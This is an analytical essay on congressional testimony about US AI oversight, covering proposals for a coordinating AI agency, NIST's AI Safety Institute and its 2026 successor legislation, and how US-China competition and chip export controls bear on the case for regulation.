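Murdick was less committed to licensing than a quick reading of his testimony suggests. He told the members that "if" the country was going to license AI software, it would probably need to update the powers of existing agencies and might need a new one. He called the possible new agency "semi-independent" and gave it three tasks:

- It could check how existing agencies use AI and oversee its use by others.
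- It could be the first place to go with a problem and direct people to the right help, in government or outside it.
- It could cover uses of AI that no existing agency regulates.

None of these tasks involves issuing licences. The agency he described would mostly coordinate other agencies, such as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which already regulate particular industries or business practices.

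Murdick wanted several questions answered before Congress created a new AI agency. Which existing powers need clarifying, and which agencies should hold them? Could the government adapt an existing agency? How long would a new one take to set up, and how much would politics slow it down? How could industry regulators apply their expertise without neglecting problems that cross industries? He also asked who would pay, and mentioned licensing and certification as possible sources of money. That funding could increase the risk of regulatory capture, another of his worries, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees. If the agency relied on fees from a few large AI companies, its officials would find it hard to make decisions those companies opposed.

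Chowdhury wanted a similar body with less power. Her "Office of Responsible Use of Technology" would lend expertise to existing regulators, study how AI affects Americans and help agencies keep their licensing rules compatible, but would not regulate companies itself. She also wanted a global organisation of governments, companies and civil society, with some power to enforce its decisions on problems too big for any one country. Murdick preferred to start with domestic regulation. He thought the United States could lead through it and that starting there would protect democratic decision-making.

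By 2024 Murdick was leaning further towards existing agencies. He and Daniels noted that laws such as the Civil Rights Act already cover some of the harms, and that using them is faster than working out a new agency's powers. They also partly answered his question about regulatory capture. To avoid capture, the government would need its own large, skilled staff to test models, which would be expensive and hard to recruit. Making companies do the testing would be cheaper, but could let the biggest set standards that suit their own products.

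The two authors thought regulatory capture might matter less if the government wanted to reduce risks rather than eliminate them. That is doubtful, because a captured regulator may not reduce risks much either.

Relying on old laws to regulate AI became harder in June 2024, when the Supreme Court ended the Chevron doctrine, under which judges had accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. In a Fortune opinion article summarised by CSET, Murdick and Daniels discussed the decision and called for "nimble, forward-thinking policies". Agencies can still apply old laws to AI, but judges now have more freedom to disagree with their interpretations.

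### Babin's question about NIST

Brian Babin gave Murdick a chance to talk about NIST's wider role. He asked how the country could innovate through "bottom-up, consensus-based standards" rather than regulation from above, and what part NIST had played in enabling innovation in AI. Murdick talked about balanced investment, the damage that export rules had done to American satellite makers, and the need to monitor policies. He didn't mention NIST. (This account leaves out his written answers to members' later questions, which begin on page 107 of the printed record and are missing from the web version.)

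Matheny argued that NIST should have enough resources to keep applying its AI Risk Management Framework and to participate fully in setting international standards. Delangue asked for more funding for NIST and for versions of the framework that fit particular kinds of system, such as language models.

Later in 2023, the Biden administration greatly expanded NIST's role by creating the AI Safety Institute there to evaluate advanced AI models. Daniels and Murdick called the institute promising but doubted that it had enough resources for its assigned work. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025.

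In June 2026 Obernolte introduced the AI Security and Innovation Act, which would give CAISI a basis in law and rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The U.S. Congress' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) lists Babin, by then the committee's chairman, and Valerie Foushee among the cosponsors. The committee approved the bill 29–0, a week after the introduction date given in AIP's *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026). Members added work on standards for AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, and on AI systems that do AI research. According to Modern Action, a site that tracks bills, testing would be voluntary for companies, and the centre could not regulate them.

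The bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Congress had provided up to $10 million for 2026, Roll Call reported, and Babin said he supported a higher figure. The centre could still receive less than the authorised amount, because authorising money only permits Congress to spend it. Obernolte offered one amendment to raise the amount to $100 million and another to let the centre hire enough technical experts, but withdrew both.

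He had proposed similar support elsewhere. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a draft bill by Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, also covers the centre. Cybersecurity Dive reported that it would provide $300 million over three years and allow salaries above the usual government limits, which would help with the staffing problem Daniels and Murdick had described. But the draft would also override state AI laws, and civil society and labour groups objected.

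The AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act, which the committee also approved 29–0, is the closest match to Murdick's call for incident reporting. NIST would work with the government's cybersecurity agency to define AI flaws, collect reports of them and build a national database. All reporting would be voluntary, although Murdick had wanted some to be compulsory. NIST isn't a regulator, so it couldn't order a company to fix a reported flaw. Legis1 reported that some progressive Democrats and consumer advocates had pressed for binding rules on AI safety and labelling, but the committee chose voluntary standards.

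Committee approval is the latest step on record for both bills, which face the same January deadline as the bills on skills.

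## Competition with China and checking whether policies work

A common objection to regulating AI in the United States is that China will get ahead if American companies have to slow down. Murdick answered this objection near the start of his testimony, before he proposed any oversight. He also wanted the government to check whether its measures against China, such as limits on chip exports, were working as intended.

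### Why fear of China should not stop oversight

Murdick made three claims about China in his spoken and written testimony:

- China is a peer of the United States in AI, "never far ahead and never far behind either".
- Its government puts surveillance and military command first. Surveillance includes recognising people by their faces or the way they walk. Command systems appeal to leaders who want central control and may not trust their officers to carry out orders.
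- Large language models are not a priority for it, because a chatbot might produce text that threatens the Communist Party's political control.

Murdick concluded that fear of Chinese AI should not deter the United States from overseeing its own industry. If Beijing was restricting its chatbots, American rules for chatbots would give China little advantage. When Lucas asked how political values shaped research in the two countries, Murdick said the Chinese government was passing restrictive rules because a Chinese chatbot might bring up Tiananmen Square or link China's president with Winnie the Pooh.

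*The Illusion of China's AI Prowess* (Toner, Xiao and Ding, 2023), published in Foreign Affairs that month, reached the same conclusion. Helen Toner was Murdick's colleague at CSET, so the article isn't independent support, but its reasoning was different. Murdick thought China's leaders did not much want language models, whereas Toner, Xiao and Ding described Chinese labs that badly wanted them but were struggling to build them. Chinese researchers told them that China's models were at least two or three years behind. One Chinese chief executive joked to Xiao that the country's models couldn't even count to ten, because eight and nine recall the protests of 1989. Toner, Xiao and Ding found 17 Chinese models that used Nvidia's chips and only three built with Chinese ones.

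Toner, Xiao and Ding thought the United States could regulate AI because it was well ahead of China. *Regulate or Compete?*, an essay on an online forum, also defended guardrails partly by arguing that the American lead was large. If China catches up, these arguments weaken more than Murdick's, because he expected the gap to stay small.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had taken the opposing view before the Senate in May 2023, warning that regulation could slow American industry so much that "China or somebody else makes faster progress". A hearing record published by the U.S. House of Representatives includes a narrower objection from later that year. The speaker accepted rules for particular high-risk uses of AI, but argued that suppressing "core AI innovation" at home would not stop China. This objection counts more against Matheny's tests for very large models than against Murdick's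 wish to inspect sentencing algorithms.

### Counting graduates and papers

Comparing totals for China and the United States can easily mislead, because China has far more people. Murdick's written statement said that China had 1.6 million undergraduate graduates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics in 2019, about 3.9 times the United States' 412,000. But he told Babin, who was worried about China's research output, that China's population was about 4.25 times as large. By these figures, China produced about 9% fewer of these graduates per head than the United States.

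The total number of graduates is a better guide to how many engineers Chinese companies can hire, and the figure per head to how far each country steers its students towards these subjects. Neither figure shows how many of the graduates can build an AI system.

Lucas repeated the charter's point that nine of the ten universities publishing the most AI papers were Chinese. A ranking like this favours countries that concentrate research in a few huge universities. Suppose country A has ten universities that each publish 1,000 papers a year, and country B has 50 that each publish 900. Country A takes all ten places, although it publishes 10,000 papers and country B publishes 45,000. The ranking also leaves out companies, including those that had built the chatbots Congress was worried about.

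Lucas also said that Chinese papers received nearly the same share of citations as American ones, which was better evidence of quality than his other figure. Murdick advised the committee to look at patents, investment, talent and job advertisements too. He told Haley Stevens, a Michigan Democrat, that the United States and its allies together were stronger than China on many of these measures.

### What happened to the three claims

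The claim about language models was doubtful even in June 2023, because Chinese labs had already built at least the 20 models that Toner, Xiao and Ding counted. Within two years, the claim was clearly wrong.

Murdick was right that political control would shape the rules. *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China* (Sheehan, 2026) describes a Chinese regulation that took effect in mid-2023 and required developers to register their models and test them on thousands of sensitive questions before public release. A model had to give "correct" answers to at least 90% of them. Some companies waited months for approval, and others gave up on chatbots and turned to industrial uses of AI. But China's leading companies then began to release models that rivalled American ones and ran more efficiently. In early 2025 DeepSeek's success cut hundreds of billions of dollars from the value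 of American technology companies.

Murdick had inferred from the censors' fears that China's leaders would hold the technology back. Instead, they found a way to censor chatbots and release them. He repeated the mistake in the Senate in September 2023, when the new regulation was already in force, writing that advances in language models were less relevant to competition with China than people might think.

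Murdick's claim that China would stay close proved much more accurate. According to Sheehan, China largely caught up, but American companies then regained some of their advantage in the year to June 2026, helped by having far more capital and computing power. DeepSeek's models are open-weight, so anyone, including American companies, can download and run them.

Some of this progress may have come from distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. CSET's *US crackdown threat could shake out China's 'distillation' AI copycats* (2026) summarised growing American concern that Chinese companies were using distillation to copy advanced models cheaply. Sheehan credits China's own strengths, noting that the country produces more top-tier AI researchers than any other and that large companies such as Alibaba have the engineers and technical resources to build at scale.

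The claim that surveillance and military command came first is harder to test. Toner told the Washington Post, in remarks quoted in CSET's *Will China Overtake the U.S. on AI?*, that the Chinese government had given companies access to giant sets of facial recognition data. American companies had put less into this kind of AI. This shows a strong Chinese interest in surveillance, but not that surveillance ranked above economic growth. Lucas's opening statement described state investment funds, "national AI champions" and tax breaks for startups. China's national plan aims for world leadership in AI by 2030.

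Murdick's conclusion can still hold without the claim about language models, but it needs other support. A delay matters more if two countries are closely matched. A company with a six-month lead loses half of it by waiting three months for a test.

Sheehan offers a better reason not to fear oversight. China had the world's most burdensome AI regulations for four years and caught up during that time. He thinks capital, researchers and computing power matter much more than regulation, and he doesn't think the regulations helped. This is good evidence that a country can regulate heavily and still progress quickly, though China might have caught up sooner without the regulations.

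Many American politicians are still not persuaded. In May 2026 Trump cancelled the signing of an order on AI hours before the ceremony, because he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China. Two weeks later he signed a weaker version, which set up voluntary government testing of powerful models 30 days before release instead of 90.

### Openness, trust and Taiwan

The other witnesses disagreed about where the American advantage came from. Delangue credited openness, telling the members that most recent progress rested on papers and software anyone could use, including the paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT. He argued that secrecy slows the United States more than China, but gave no measurement of either effect.

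Ted Lieu asked how America could lead if its rivals could copy open-source work. He described an immigrant in his district who was creating a much faster chip. Lieu thought such people chose the United States over Beijing partly because American laws protect their inventions. Delangue replied that American leadership had come from open science and was shrinking as research became less open.

Later events partly support both men. Toner, Xiao and Ding found that Chinese labs relied heavily on reproducing and adapting foreign research, so openness did help China. But labs can also distill closed models, because distillation needs only the model's answers. Keeping a model closed therefore protects it less than Lieu might have hoped, and still prevents American universities and startups from building on it.

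Chowdhury told the committee that "the real competitive advantage is trustworthiness". She had advised large companies on AI, and estimated that 99% of the time they rejected a system, it was because they couldn't reliably predict what it would do. That may be true of cautious corporations, but the rise of Chinese models, which have to comply with state censorship, suggests that many other users care more about ability and cost.

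Matheny also expected safety to be a selling point, and he warned that a major AI accident could destroy the American lead, much as nuclear accidents had set back nuclear power. That warning is a stronger argument for oversight than Murdick's claim about language models because it doesn't depend on China's priorities.

Rich McCormick, a Georgia Republican, raised a different danger, the concentration of AI chip production in Taiwan. Matheny said the United States depended on Taiwan for 90% of its most advanced chips. A Chinese invasion would be an economic catastrophe, so he wanted Taiwan's defences to be strong enough to deter one. Losing those chips seems a much bigger threat to American AI than a few months of safety testing.

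### Measuring the effect of chip controls

In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Murdick wanted the government to measure whether controls like these cut off an adversary's access, whether they hurt American companies, and whether they led to workarounds that slowed AI innovation as a whole.

Murdick told Babin that Congress had to keep watching and adjusting because China would try to counter anything the United States did. He compared the rivalry to grappling, in which a wrestler doesn't panic when an opponent puts an arm on his shoulder, because he knows how to respond. But the comparison makes the task sound easier than it is, because a wrestler feels at once whether a hold is working, while an official may need years of data to tell whether a policy is.

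Even access to chips is hard to measure. Suppose Chinese companies bought 100,000 advanced American chips in the year before a ban and 40,000 in the year after. Legal sales fell by 60%, but if smugglers brought in another 20,000 and Chinese companies rented 15,000 in foreign data centres, they could still use 75,000, only 25% fewer than before. An official would also have to estimate what would have happened without the ban. If growing demand would have raised purchases to 200,000, the ban reduced access by more than 60%.

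The controls had a gap because Chinese groups could still legally rent the best American chips from companies such as Amazon and Microsoft, as Toner, Xiao and Ding noted in 2023.

*The Policy Playbook* from CSET explained why the government couldn't do this analysis well. Intelligence agencies assess foreign threats, and other agencies and research organisations study narrower questions. Few of them have a reason to look at effects outside their own area. A study of Chinese chip supplies might miss an American company's lost sales.

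The government also had too few people. Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon official, told the Senate Homeland Security Committee at a September 2023 hearing that the Chinese memory-chip maker YMTC had reportedly employed 800 people full time for more than two years to find alternatives to American technology. The entire American export-control agency, he said, had 300 staff and a budget that was about to shrink after inflation. He supported the controls, but thought the government was losing its ability to enforce them and to judge where they would work.

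The evidence on the chip controls since then is mixed. They clearly hurt American companies. Nvidia expected a $5.5 billion loss from new licensing rules for its H20 chip, according to CSET's *Is It Too Late to Slow China's AI Development?* (2025). Nvidia had legally worked around earlier controls by designing the H20 to comply with them.

The controls did not keep China from building competitive models, but they may have slowed it down. In the opinion article *The U.S. Can Win the AI Race*, Field claims that one Chinese model came out late because domestic chips performed worse than Nvidia's. Sheehan thinks greater computing power has helped American companies pull ahead again, but those companies also have more money to spend on chips, so the controls aren't the only reason for their lead.

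The long-term effect may be different. CNAS (2023) published an argument that the controls would push China to make its own chips, and that the United States would then lose its leverage. On this view, the United States should keep China dependent on American chips and cut off the supply only when necessary. A fall in Chinese purchases could then be a sign that the controls were failing, if Chinese factories were replacing the imports.

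Politicians have also used competition with China to justify selling more chips abroad. In May 2025, David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, cited the need to win the race when he defended exports of advanced chips to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, according to Foreign Affairs' *The Real AI Race*. Without agreed measures of success, politicians can use the same goal to justify opposite policies.

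### The satellite precedent

As an example of a policy that backfired, Murdick told Babin that American rules against dealing with China had shrunk the American satellite business. European and Japanese companies had gained customers by developing satellites without parts covered by the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the American rules on exporting military technology.

Murdick's written statement places "a similar situation" in the 1980s, which is too early. In 1988 the Reagan administration agreed to let China launch American-made satellites. The events Murdick described to Babin followed a 1998 law in which Congress put commercial communications satellites back under the arms export rules, after a scandal over American companies' help to Chinese rocket engineers. European manufacturers then began to advertise "ITAR-free" satellites. A law signed in January 2013 let the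 president relax the rules, though not for exports to China.

The correct dates help Murdick's case because they show that Congress took about 14 years to change course. But the export rules weren't the only cause of the industry's trouble. The satellite phone companies Iridium and Globalstar went bankrupt between 1999 and 2002, and demand for new satellites fell. An analyst who blamed the rules for every lost sale would have overstated their cost.

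CSET's *Decoupling in Strategic Technologies* studied the satellite controls for lessons about AI. *The Policy Playbook* cites it on the need for allies. Murdick told Stevens that export controls would work only if allies applied them together, and the chip controls support his point. Senator Maggie Hassan, who chaired the September 2023 hearing, said the chip controls would have been far less effective if the Netherlands and Japan had not limited their own exports of chipmaking equipment.

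### An office to watch the competition

Murdick hoped that the proposed Office of Global Competition Analysis would improve the government's monitoring. Two weeks before he testified, Senators Michael Bennet, Todd Young and Mark Warner had introduced a bill to create the office, which would have compared the United States with other countries in important technologies. The bill did not become law before that Congress ended in January 2025.

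In the Senate that September, Murdick described what such a body could track using public information:

- who leads in vital research
- which problems rivals are paying to solve
- where people are applying new technologies
- where skilled workers go after training
- which points in supply chains are vulnerable

He wanted permanent experts to do this work, not just political appointees who leave with each administration.

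All of this would help officials see who is ahead, but it would not show whether a policy had worked. Chinese companies might have fewer chips than American companies because of export controls or because they have less money. To tell the difference, officials would have to record the situation before a policy begins and compare the results with a reasonable estimate of what would have happened without it. They should also decide in advance which results would make them change the policy, or they will be tempted to call any result a success. Murdick called for constant evaluation but did not propose rules like these.

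Murdick said that giving a new organisation too much money at the beginning leads to mistakes, while one with a small budget that never grows achieves nothing. He preferred to begin with a simple system and a clear mission, and to expand the funding in stages.

Murdick also wanted officials to choose more carefully which threats to worry about. Jeff Alstott of RAND warned the senators that AI could help terrorists make biological weapons. Murdick replied that the necessary information was already easy to find, and that it was more urgent to make companies screen orders for custom DNA. Alstott's colleagues were running an experiment that could help settle the disagreement by comparing how quickly teams with and without AI could design such a weapon.

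Murdick's advice to take small steps and learn from them resembles the way China makes its AI rules. Sheehan describes a series of narrow regulations, each of which refines the tools of earlier ones and leaves details to technical standards. Chinese officials understood little about algorithms when they began meeting companies in 2022, but they learned a great deal from years of designing tests and reviewing the results, and enforcement became faster and more reasonable. However, they mostly learned how to run the system. Murdick wanted governments to learn whether their rules achieve their purpose, which faster approvals do not show.
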